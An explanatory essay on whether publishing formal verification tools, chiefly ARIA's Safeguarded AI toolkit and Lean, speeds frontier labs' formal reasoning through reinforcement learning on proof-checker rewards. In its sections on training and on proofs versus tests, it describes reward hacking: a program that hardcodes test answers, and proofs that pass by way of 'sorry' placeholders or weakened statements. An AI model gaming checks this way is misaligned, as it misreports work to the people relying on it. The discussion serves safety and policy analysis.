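# Publishing AI verification tools openly: does it speed up formal reasoning at frontier labs?

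## How a proof checker can be used to train a language model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas tests try only some inputs. A computer can check the proof step by step. For decades, proofs took so much labour to write that the method was confined to a few critical components. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, where 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Language models can now write a growing share of such proofs. They also write code faster than people can review it, which is why some safety researchers and funders want to build better proof-checking tools and give them away. But a tool that checks a model's output can also score it, and a developer can train a model on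 the score. The question is whether publishing these tools makes the most capable models good at formal reasoning sooner, meaning the writing of specifications, programs and proofs that a machine can check.

### A specification, a proof and a kernel

Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, software in which people or models write proofs and a machine checks them. Rocq and Isabelle are others. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two integers. In Lean the function, the requirement and a proof can look like this:

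```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_spec (a b : Int) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. The theorem is the specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. For any integers a and b, the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. Everything after `by` is the proof. `unfold` replaces the function's name with its definition, `split` divides the argument into the cases a ≤ b and a > b, and `omega`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, finishes each case. Lean accepts the proof, so the theorem holds for every pair of integers, including pairs that nobody would think to test.

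Swapping only the two outcomes, so that the second line reads `if a ≤ b then a else b`, makes the function return the smaller number. When a ≤ b, the proof must now show that b ≤ a, which is false for a = 2 and b = 5. `omega` finds no proof, Lean reports an error at that step, and the attempt fails.

Commands such as `omega` are complex programs that may have bugs, so Lean requires each one to produce a complete proof in a primitive logical language. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks that proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. Kleppmann argues that this suits language models particularly well, because if a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again.

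However, a file can compile without proving the intended statement. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof and gives only a warning. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the common failures of machine-written proofs, along with extra axioms and theorems that restate the problem in an easier form. The AXLE service, a free online Lean tool from Axiom Math, therefore compares each candidate with a separate file that contains the intended statement, and allows only three standard axioms. This comparison cannot catch a weak specification. If the specification above had omitted its last clause, for example, a function that returned |a| + |b| would have passed. It also cannot rule out a soundness bug in the proof checker that lets a false statement through.

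In Lean, the user controls the proof. With tools such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver handles the routine logic. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs quicker to write but narrows what they can express. Both kinds of tool serve the same purpose in training, because each takes a candidate proof or annotated program and reports whether it passes.

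### The parts of an assurance toolkit

A kernel alone would help few engineers. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, is paying for what it calls a mathematical assurance toolkit. In November 2025 it said it would publish the toolkit openly so that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, could use it to advance formal reasoning. The agency's plans and the existing Lean tools suggest that the toolkit would include the following parts.

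| Part | Use in verifying a system | Possible use to a model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Accepts or rejects a finished proof | A verdict on each attempt without a human marker |
| Specification and modelling languages | State what a program, or a power grid, has to do | New subjects in which a machine can mark the work |
| Proof libraries such as Mathlib | Supply theorems that new proofs can cite | Text to learn from and facts to look up |
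| Worked examples | Show engineers how to build a verified system | Demonstrations to imitate |
| Task generators | Produce benchmarks and exercises | A stock of problems to practise on |
| Fast parallel checking | Lets many people or agents work at once | More scored attempts per hour |
| Interfaces for human review | Help people find errors in a specification | Better specifications, so a more faithful score |

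Mathlib, the community library of mathematics in Lean, holds more than 250,000 theorems. Worked examples and task generators overlap more than they appear to in the table, because turning one into the other takes almost no effort. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) took existing programs, many with proofs, and deleted the implementations and proofs, leaving holes for a model to fill. It also used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. The resulting benchmark has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. AXLE has a command that automatically replaces every proof in a file with `sorry`. A publisher who releases a verified program as a demonstration has in effect also released an exercise that is known to have a solution.

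ARIA's design goes well beyond today's Lean. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she revised in May 2026, Ammann observes that today's proof infrastructure was designed for people. She wants programs, specifications and proofs to be structured objects that software can query and merge, instead of text files. She also wants many agents to work in parallel on their own copies, and a checker close to the model, possibly on the same machines, so that the cycle of proposing and checking keeps pace with an AI agent. The toolkit should also handle certificates, which are compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system is safe. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a physical system settles down instead of running out of control. A certificate may be very hard to find but is comparatively easy to check.

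Proofs are easier to check than to find, which is the reason to let untrusted AI do the searching. A trainer looks for the same property in a scorer. Ammann's list of requirements does not mention model training, but a training run also needs a checker that is fast, parallel and close to the model. The review interfaces are only indirectly useful to a trainer, because they exist so that people can question a specification, look for hidden assumptions and trace where a choice came from.

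In British policy, "assurance" usually means something broader. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word for any way to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems, including audits, testing and certification. It counts more than 524 companies in the UK market. An auditor in that market might examine a firm's record-keeping or test a hiring model for bias. Very little of this work produces a verdict that a machine can compute in a second, so little of it could be used for the training described below.

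### Training on a verdict

Earlier methods of training chatbots relied on people to compare answers, and on a second model that learned to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces that second model with a program. The program may compare a final answer with a key, run unit tests or check a proof.

1. The training software picks a task, such as the specification of `larger` with the function and the proof left blank. The model writes several attempts, often eight. They differ because the model draws each word at random from the probabilities it has computed.
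2. The software inserts each attempt into the file and runs the checker on it.
3. An attempt that the checker accepts earns a reward of 1. Any other attempt earns 0.
4. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model's internal weights so that the words in better-than-average attempts become more likely and the words in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

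Tan ran this loop on Dafny tasks in batches of 16, with eight attempts at each task, so each batch needed up to 128 checks. The whole run used about 200,000 calls to the verifier and no human marking.

The most common rule for the comparison in step 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). There the scorer was itself a trained model, but the formula is the same when a proof checker supplies the rewards:

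advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the two successes have the same total weight as the six failures, in the opposite direction. Every word of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so when a proof fails because of one bad step out of ten, training penalizes the nine good steps too.

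Two further terms in the formula limit how much training changes the model. The first caps how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of a word. The second penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, though some trainers, including Tan, leave it out.

For a group of eight, the arithmetic gives:

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
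|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

A rare success earns a large advantage, but this does not give the task as a whole more influence. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The total update from one task equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average update direction of the successes and that of the failures. The model therefore learns the most from a task when half its attempts succeed, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.331 for one success in eight.

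### Why the supply of tasks matters as much as the checker

The first and last rows of that table, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, are a problem for training. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the software does not divide zero by zero.) The model therefore doesn't change, even though it has used computing time and the checker has judged all eight attempts correctly.

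How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. Tan uses this formula to explain why training on few tasks is hard. With eight attempts, a task that the model solves half the time produces a mixed group 99% of the time. This falls to 34% at a success rate of 5%, and to 8% at a success rate of 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the same reasoning to 215,608 ordinary mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that a model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight. Those problems have final answers instead of formal proofs, and the share for a collection of verification tasks could be higher or lower, depending on how hard the tasks are for the model.

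A trainer can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to use larger groups. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the task with a 1% success rate gives a useful group 47% of the time, but this takes eight times as many attempts and checks. The trainer can also discard groups in which all rewards are the same and draw new tasks, which saves the update but not the generating and checking. A third option is partial credit. Tan's first run gave 0.1 to a program that compiled but failed verification, so eight failures could still earn different rewards, but the model then drifted towards programs that merely compiled. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies partial credit to individual proof steps, with small penalties for steps that Lean finds faulty. This partly solves the problem of the proof with nine good steps, but it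 requires a checker that reports where a proof went wrong.

The most direct remedy is a better set of tasks, hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. Tan goes as far as to say that "the data distribution is part of the reward function." As the model improves, it begins to solve some of these tasks every time, and they stop contributing to training. A fixed set of worked examples will therefore lose its training value for a given lab after a while, but a generator that can keep producing harder problems will remain useful. The task generator deserves at least as much scrutiny as the kernel when assessing how much a release helps a frontier lab, especially since labs that want a sound kernel can already download Lean.

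Speed is the other constraint. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, timed the training of a prover with 8 billion parameters. With 64 copies of Lean running in parallel and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, scoring 1,024 attempts took about 420 seconds, roughly 40% of a 1,050-second training step. Expensive graphics processors often sat idle. The time limit also meant that the model received no reward for some correct proofs. When the researchers gave timed-out proofs longer, 58.1% of those that reached a verdict were valid.

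To fix this, they trained a second model to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. After about 90 seconds, the system kept the results Lean had returned and used predictions for the rest. This made training steps about 31% shorter. After one pass through the data, the prover solved 62.2% of a standard problem set on its first attempt, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained only on Lean's results.

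These figures roughly limit how much a faster checker could help. If scoring takes 40% of each step, even an instantaneous checker would let the lab run only about 1.7 times as many steps in the same period. A lab with money could also get much of this speedup by renting more ordinary processors, since attempts are independent and can be checked in parallel. A new checker design might matter more where proofs take longer to check, as they may for large programs. For mathematics in Lean, publishing a faster checker seems more likely to save labs money than to remove a barrier to training.

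### Text, scorer and tool

A release can reach a model by three routes, and RLVR is only one of them.

The simplest way is to train the model on text written for the checker. A model that learns to predict the next word of proofs and programs in Lean becomes better at writing them, even if no one runs the checker. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) describes an early case, in which researchers extracted the individual steps of human proofs from Mathlib and trained a model on them. Milikic and colleagues first trained their models for predicting the checker's verdict on about 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Lean source code and documentation. That is a small amount of text for a general language model. This scarcity limits how much a model can learn by imitation, but it also means that a good library of verified software would add proportionally more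 to the existing text than the same number of lines of Python would add to existing Python. Once text is public, a lab can collect it along with everything else on the web, with no special effort and perhaps without deciding to work on formal reasoning.

To use the released checker as a scorer, a lab has to connect it to its training software, assemble tasks, guard against `sorry` and similar ways to pass the check without a complete proof, and pay for the computing. The computing can be inexpensive at small scale. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes an experiment that trained on 10,000 tasks, with four attempts at each and 15 seconds allowed for every check, and needed four graphics processors for less than a day. Building good interfaces has long been part of the work. The 2022 work on Mathlib produced lean-gym, a simple text interface to Lean,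 because the earlier setup scaled badly to large numbers of parallel workers.

The third route does not change the model's weights. A trained model calls the checker while it works, reads the errors and tries again. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an elaborate version in which agents inspect the state of an unfinished proof, search for relevant theorems, run several proof commands at once and hand parts of the problem to other agents. The system accepts the final proof only if it passes Comparator, a strict checker that runs separately from the software the agents used during the search. Tan found that such scaffolding can make a large difference. With the same underlying model, a system that broke problems into smaller goals and revised its proofs solved 69.2% of a pilot set of Lean tasks, against 46.2% for one that only repaired its errors.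 Anyone with the tools and a capable model can get this benefit, even if the model's developer never trained it with the checker.

In practice, each method produces data that the others can use. Proofs that a model finds by trial and error become training text once the checker accepts them. Milikic and colleagues built part of their corpus this way. They trained a model on valid proofs, had it attempt the same theorems again and used Lean to label the results. Including the public proofs they had gathered, the corpus contained 4.84 million programs, 44.8% of them valid. The failures were useful too, because the models had to learn what an invalid proof looks like.

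AXLE shows how hard it would be to separate a proof checker's uses. Xin and colleagues list its main workloads as reinforcement learning, proving by agents and building datasets, and the same service handles all of them, with more than 500 million requests answered so far. A request to verify a safety-critical program and a request to score a training attempt both consist of a candidate file and a statement to compare it with. AXLE's operator can at least see how many requests each account sends, because the service requires a key and divides capacity among its users. The publisher of a downloadable checker can't see how people use it on their own machines.

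## The case for publishing verification tools openly

ARIA chose to publish its toolkit rather than keep it for the teams it funds, and one of its stated reasons was that frontier labs could use the toolkit to train their models. Other advocates of AI-assisted verification, including an academic and a company that specialises in proofs about software, base their arguments mainly on the state of software security. If publication made the labs progress faster, some of these arguments would still hold, while others would depend on whether the extra speed was worth having.

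### How ARIA came to its decision

The toolkit is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan, set out by its first director, David Dalrymple, in the first version of the programme thesis (2024), was to use frontier AI to build "gatekeepers", systems that would let an AI agent run a power grid or a supply chain only within limits that people had agreed and a machine could check. Some teams would build the languages, the checker and the interfaces, one organisation would adapt frontier models to work with these tools, and other teams would apply the results. ARIA (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million for the machine-learning work, and Dalrymple expected much of that research to stay private by default.

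From the start, Dalrymple wanted the checker to have an interface through which a training loop could submit a neural network, verify proofs about it and receive a counterexample or a helpful error message when a proof failed. ARIA's February 2025 call for software teams counted meeting the machine-learning researchers' requirements for that interface as one measure of success. But the networks were controllers for particular systems, and the people training them would have worked inside the organisation ARIA chose.

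ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work in autumn 2025. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same pattern. He now expected many of the abilities that applicants were to develop to "come online soon by default," so he thought he would probably reject them all. He wanted to broaden the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

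He said frontier AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that a set of tools and examples, such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol, could be invaluable to them. ARIA would release the toolkit as open source "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities," which he called a win-win.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, published the second version of the thesis in May 2026. She confirmed that ARIA had moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, from machine learning to tooling. She also renumbered the programme's technical areas. Technical Area 1, formerly Scaffolding, is now Tooling. Applications moved from Technical Area 3 to Technical Area 2, replacing the machine-learning work. In ARIA's older documents, "TA2" therefore refers to research that no longer exists.

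Under the new thesis, tooling work is open source or permissively licensed by default, while applications may include proprietary or sensitive parts. Ammann expects the programme to have an effect in three ways. First, the funded teams will build verified systems that people can use, starting with cybersecurity. Second, researchers, startups, labs and other adopters will build on the open toolkit after the programme ends. Third, working examples will change what engineers and policymakers believe is achievable. The open licence matters most to the second, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from people ARIA never funded.

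Labs thus appear among the toolkit's users, but Ammann does not repeat Dalrymple's statement that they could train on it. Her open questions are whether AI models will remain steerable, how quickly verification can spread to new fields, who will maintain the tools when the programme ends, and what new challenges success would bring, but they do not include faster progress in AI capabilities. She comes closest to raising it in a passage on social science research, where she asks how to mitigate the downsides of AI-enabled research instead of leaving them as "externalities". She may consider the matter settled, or too minor for a funding document. The claim that it is a benefit for labs to train on the toolkit comes from one interview answer, and neither director estimates how much this would speed up the labs' progress.

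### What the programme has released

Little of the toolkit is public yet. In April 2026, the programme's shared code repository listed three tools. Two are small utilities for programmers who use AI assistants. One switches an assistant's settings between projects, and the other keeps local copies of code for the assistant to consult. The third, Petrinaut, is a browser-based editor for Petri nets, diagrams that model systems where many things happen at once. HASH, the company leading the programme's research on how people and AI work together, reported in May 2026 that it had also released a database engine, a registry of shared data types and a preview of a query language. HASH developed these for its own product and thinks they suit the toolkit.

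Geolog is closer to formal verification. It combines a specification language with a database that only adds records and so preserves their history. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026) is a public copy of an early prototype, and its introduction credits Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with writing both the introduction and practically the entire project. This fits Dalrymple's view that general models would soon do much of the work he had planned to train specialised models to do. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* promises open-source building blocks from the research group behind a more ambitious version of Geolog, though it concedes that the programme as a whole will probably not reach all its goals.

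According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's mathematicians are to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the toolkit's languages. Some of their projects have closed and others are still running.

The software above includes neither the fast, parallel proof checker that Ammann wants nor the worked examples that Dalrymple thought would be invaluable to labs. Those examples may come from applications. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, on targets that range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. But ARIA's open-source default covers only tooling. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's example of something a lab could train on, would count as an application, so its builders might be free to keep parts of it private. The policy therefore makes it more likely that the checker will be published than the examples, although the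 examples may be more useful to a lab.

### Stronger models make the tools more useful

Dalrymple argues that labs and ARIA would both gain if labs trained their next models on the toolkit. A proof checker cannot write proofs, so the toolkit's usefulness to a grid operator depends on the model that uses it. Models trained on the toolkit would write better proofs in its languages, and every user of the toolkit would benefit when those models came out. The labs would gain a supply of difficult tasks, and ARIA would gain better models without paying to train them.

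This argument is especially strong for a new toolkit. Models have learned Lean from Mathlib and years of public discussion. ARIA's languages have no comparable body of text, so models will probably write them badly at first. Someone could put a manual in the prompt or train a specialised model, but ARIA has just stopped funding specialised training. If the tools are published, the labs can do that training at their own expense.

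The argument depends on labs wanting ARIA's tasks, which is uncertain. A lab that wants to improve its models at formal proof can already use Lean, which has a large library and existing training software, and may see no reason to support a second set of languages that few people use. ARIA would then have an open toolkit that models use poorly.

Dalrymple said in the same interview that he expects many of the capabilities for this kind of work to arrive soon by default, and that he believes the toolkit could be invaluable to labs. These views are in tension, but both can be true if labs would develop general skill at proof anyway and the toolkit mainly adds fluency in ARIA's own languages. Publication would then help the toolkit's users a lot but do little to speed up AI in general. But if the toolkit is valuable because it supplies hard tasks that labs cannot get elsewhere, publishing it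 would speed up the labs more. Dalrymple did not say which he had in mind.

He counts two winners, the labs and the people who use the toolkit, but leaves out anyone who would be worse off if general AI advanced faster. "Win-win" is a full description only if the skill that models gain stays largely within formal work or does little harm when it spreads.

### Training on proofs instead of tests

Dalrymple also thinks proofs are better to train on than tests. Labs already train models to write code and score the results with tests, which a model can pass without solving the problem. Suppose the function `larger`, which should return the larger of two integers, has two tests. It must return 5 for the inputs 2 and 5, and 7 for the inputs 7 and 3. A program that returns the expected answers for these two pairs and 0 for everything else passes both tests, and training then makes the model more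 likely to write programs like it. The same program could not satisfy the specification in Lean, because it would need a proof that covers every pair of integers, and 0 is the wrong answer for most pairs.

A proof checker would therefore give feedback that is "much harder for an AI system to 'reward hack'", as Dalrymple put it, though a model can still exploit a weak specification or a bug in the checker. If the feedback is as good as he hopes, a lab that adopts it gets a model with more skill and fewer bad habits. This is the only argument for publication in which training at frontier labs is itself a safety measure.

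For that to happen, proofs have to replace tests. A lab that adds proof tasks but keeps all its old tests would still reward the shortcuts those tests allow, and its model would also be more capable. Under an open licence, ARIA has no say in whether a lab replaces its tests or only adds to them. Cost may push labs to replace tests in areas where proof tasks become plentiful, such as cryptography or data structures. But much of what labs train models to do, such as building a website that looks right or answering a vague request, has no formal specification, and the toolkit cannot easily supply one.

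People would also have to put their effort into specifications. Kleppmann expects that as models take over writing proofs, the difficulty will shift to stating what a program should do. He thinks this is much easier than writing a proof by hand, and that models could help by translating between English and formal language. The translation might lose subtleties, but he considers that risk manageable. In ordinary engineering, a person can read the specification before the software is used. That is much harder in a training run with thousands of generated tasks, so the release would have to include the toolkit's review interfaces, and labs would have to use them.

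### The cost of waiting

Ammann's main argument is that AI can write software much faster than people can check it. She claims that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is MirrorCode, a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That is a smaller feat than her claim suggests, but people would still need a long time to review 16,000 lines. She argues that this gap leads to security failures that verification would have prevented, and that useful AI systems go unused because nobody dares to adopt them.

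Kleppmann attributes the gap to cost. Proofs like seL4's take years of specialist labour, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write them. For most software, the expected cost of bugs has therefore been lower than the cost of proving there are none, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs. AI changes this comparison by making proofs cheaper and unreviewed code more plentiful.

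Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, makes the same case on security grounds in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. With the help of Claude Mythos and other models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois takes this as a warning, because attackers can use similar models and need only one bug, while defenders have to find them all. Proof could remove whole classes of bugs before release. The company wants the field to build shared benchmarks, connect its scattered tools and then secure critical systems, with everyone publishing results for others to learn from. It also expects the benchmarks to show where models need "intermediate training signals", so its programme, like Dalrymple's, would make models better at proof. Galois would gain business from such an effort, which is a reason to treat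 its confidence with some caution.

The defensive claim has a precedent. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter. Ammann recounts that they withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But the labour of proof grew too quickly with the size of the system, a problem that AI might solve. It is harder to say how much verified software would help defenders overall.

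This evidence suggests that more software will soon be verified. It supports publishing ARIA's toolkit only if people outside the programme would verify substantially more software with it than with the tools they already have. Kleppmann's prediction gives little reason to think they would, because he writes about existing proof assistants, most of them long public, and suspects that the main obstacle will soon be engineers' habits rather than technology. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. ARIA's toolkit was still under development at the time. ARIA itself is prepared to start without the toolkit. In its essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the agency offers £20 million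 to teams that will secure important software in eight-week sprints, using "whatever AI and tooling" they can find.

The case for urgency is therefore strongest for work that existing tools handle badly, because withholding the toolkit would delay that work most. Lean and similar systems can already express proofs about ordinary code, such as a parser or an encryption library. Ammann wants the toolkit to handle mixtures of software, physical processes and uncertainty, such as a grid controller that contains a neural network and must cope with unpredictable demand.

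ARIA once hoped that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. It now says on its programme page that this hypothesis is false, and gives that as a reason for its turn to cybersecurity. If attackers can already obtain capable models, keeping a proof tool from the public denies them little and leaves many defenders without it. This argument applies to attackers with ordinary resources, but it does not address the worry about frontier labs, which could benefit from the toolkit however widely other models have spread.

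### A checker that outsiders can inspect

When a vendor tells a regulator that a machine has proved its product safe, the regulator needs to know that the checker is sound, the specification covers the right hazards and the proof refers to the product on sale. If the vendor or a government agency keeps the checker secret, the regulator has to take much of this on trust. Ammann observes that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and she wants verified components to keep their value as they pass from one organisation to another.

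This argument goes back to the programme's origins. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that a safety claim about an AI system should have three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can audit. The paper argues for this kind of assurance more than for any publication policy, but the certificate is of little use to others if they lack the means to audit it. Dalrymple's thesis contrasts the approach with the usual tests of AI models. These tests can show that a problem exists, but they provide little assurance when they find none, because users may phrase a request in a way the testers did not try or combine the model with other software.

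He also had rival states and companies in mind. In his simplified model, they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, provided the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones. They would need a checker they all trusted. ARIA gave this as a reason for the open licence in its 2025 call, which described the toolkit as the eventual platform for a global assurance mechanism and openness as critical to "justified trust" among everyone affected.

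By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The open licence remained, but she justified it by reuse, scrutiny, compatibility and the growth of a community around the tools. In her version, the argument from trust no longer depends on a treaty, but it is somewhat less urgent, because a regulator and a vendor in one country could arrange confidential access to a checker, while rival powers probably could not.

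Anthropic's release of FlashProve illustrates what inspection involves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes how FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply, so that customers can tell whether a provider has switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic and its collaborators published the protocol, the program that makes the proofs, and two programs that check them. The fast checker is written in C++, and the slow one, written in Lean, serves as a reference. The two agreed on every test proof, but the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, which only Anthropic's chosen reviewers could do if the release were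 closed.

Publishing a verification tool allows outsiders to check it, but someone with the right knowledge still has to do the checking. Lean has many users who would notice if its kernel accepted something absurd. ARIA's languages draw on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and will at first have far fewer readers able to find a subtle error. The agency may need to pay for independent reviews or second implementations to get its tools examined.

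The argument also applies to only part of a toolkit. To trust a proof, an outsider needs the checker, the definition of its logic, the specification and the proof itself. A generator of practice problems or a fast interface for training runs would not add to that trust.

### A public commons

Ammann describes the toolkit as an "open-source commons" for practical reasons. Languages and file formats are useful only if they last, and an open licence allows someone else to maintain them when the programme and its funding end in 2027. She has not yet worked out who will write the documentation, set the standards and govern the project. In its documents, ARIA does not make the common argument, in general terms, that taxpayer-funded research should belong to everyone, and its policy allows publicly funded applications to stay proprietary.

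ARIA requires teams that build the toolkit's software to offer it under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, publish everything else under a licence that requires only credit, and promise not to use patents aggressively against others. These generous terms allow a frontier lab to copy the code, adapt it for training and keep its improvements secret. The public still has the original, but gets the improvements only if the lab chooses to share them. The premise behind the commons is that many small users will gain enough to justify these terms, even if a few large companies have the computing power to gain more.

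The argument is harder to combine with Dalrymple's expectation of rapid progress by default because ARIA funds only programmes that are unlikely to succeed without it. If the toolkit meets that standard, publication gives the world, including the labs, something it would otherwise lack. If companies were about to build and release equivalent tools anyway, publication would not speed the labs up much, but the public would also have received less for its money. An advocate can still argue that the toolkit offers something distinctive for assurance but not for training. That is possible, but the advocate would have to show it for each component, and it looks doubtful for a fast proof checker because both uses need the same features.

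### If publication did speed up the labs

If the release brought strong formal reasoning to frontier labs a year sooner, the argument for public scrutiny would hardly change. A regulator would still need to inspect the checker, perhaps more urgently, because more products would come with machine-written proofs. The argument for a commons would still hold as a view about who should own publicly funded work. But the public would be paying for the toolkit and also bearing any risks of the acceleration, so ownership alone could not settle whether to publish it.

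The effect on the verification gap is more complicated, because faster labs would produce more code as well as more proofs. In an invented example, AI writes 100 million lines of code a year and proofs cover 10 million of them. Publishing the tools triples the verified code to 30 million lines, but the general progress it causes raises the total to 150 million. The verified share doubles from 10% to 20%, while the amount of unverified code grows from 90 million lines to 120 million. Someone who cares about a fixed set of critical systems, such as water plants and hospital networks, could still call this an improvement, since the new proofs may cover exactly those systems, but it would be a loss to someone worried about the total volume of unchecked AI output. Ammann's focus on critical infrastructure fits the first view better.

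The case for training on proofs would depend on whether labs stopped using the old tests. A year's acceleration might be worth accepting if models learned fewer ways to cheat, but it would not be if the old tests stayed in place.

The win-win argument is the most vulnerable to the concern that publishing speeds up frontier labs, because the toolkit's users are supposed to benefit through the labs' better models. Its defenders could not dismiss the speed-up as an accident and would have to argue that this kind of progress is worth having early. Ammann gives a reason for doubt. She writes that how much AI can help formal methods depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and that ARIA is still watching whether it can assume they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. If a model were better at proofs but harder to steer, the checker could still check its proofs, but the model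 would be less trustworthy for writing the specifications, where the checker offers no protection.

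## The case for holding verification tools back

Nobody appears to have published an objection to ARIA's decision, or to the open Lean environments in which other groups train provers. The arguments for holding such tools back come from writing about AI safety research in general, or about theorem proving as a field. They apply more directly to ARIA than to most publishers of safety research, because ARIA has said it wants labs to train on what it releases. A critic therefore only has to show that this intended use could do harm, not that labs might misappropriate the toolkit.

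### Safety gained and capability gained

Safety research can make AI more capable as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a capabilities externality, and they want researchers to judge safety work by how much it improves safety relative to general capability. If a method raises a model's score on a safety measure but also makes the model more intelligent, it is hard to tell whether the world is safer, because a more intelligent model makes fewer blunders but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both effects and, as a precaution, to prefer work with no capabilities externality at all, since many other people are already improving capabilities.

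In their questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers whether their work helps with reasoning, efficiency, scalability or recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. They also ask whether general cognitive ability predicts the skill in people, and whether the safety gain comes from a capability gain. ARIA would have to answer yes to most of these questions. The point of offering the toolkit to labs is to improve reasoning, and Dalrymple's "win-win" is a safety gain that comes from more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika count even small contributions to capabilities. In a worked example about a paper on moral behaviour in text games, they include the fact that the team made GPT-2, an early language model, generate text faster so that the experiments would finish in a reasonable time. By that standard, a fast proof checker plainly contributes to capabilities too, though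 they add that no single answer decides whether a project is worthwhile.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and found that a single dimension accounted for 71% of the variation, so they used a model's position on it as a score for general capability. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, and −28% for resistance to one automated way of tricking models into harmful answers. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a lab can raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise progress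 on safety.

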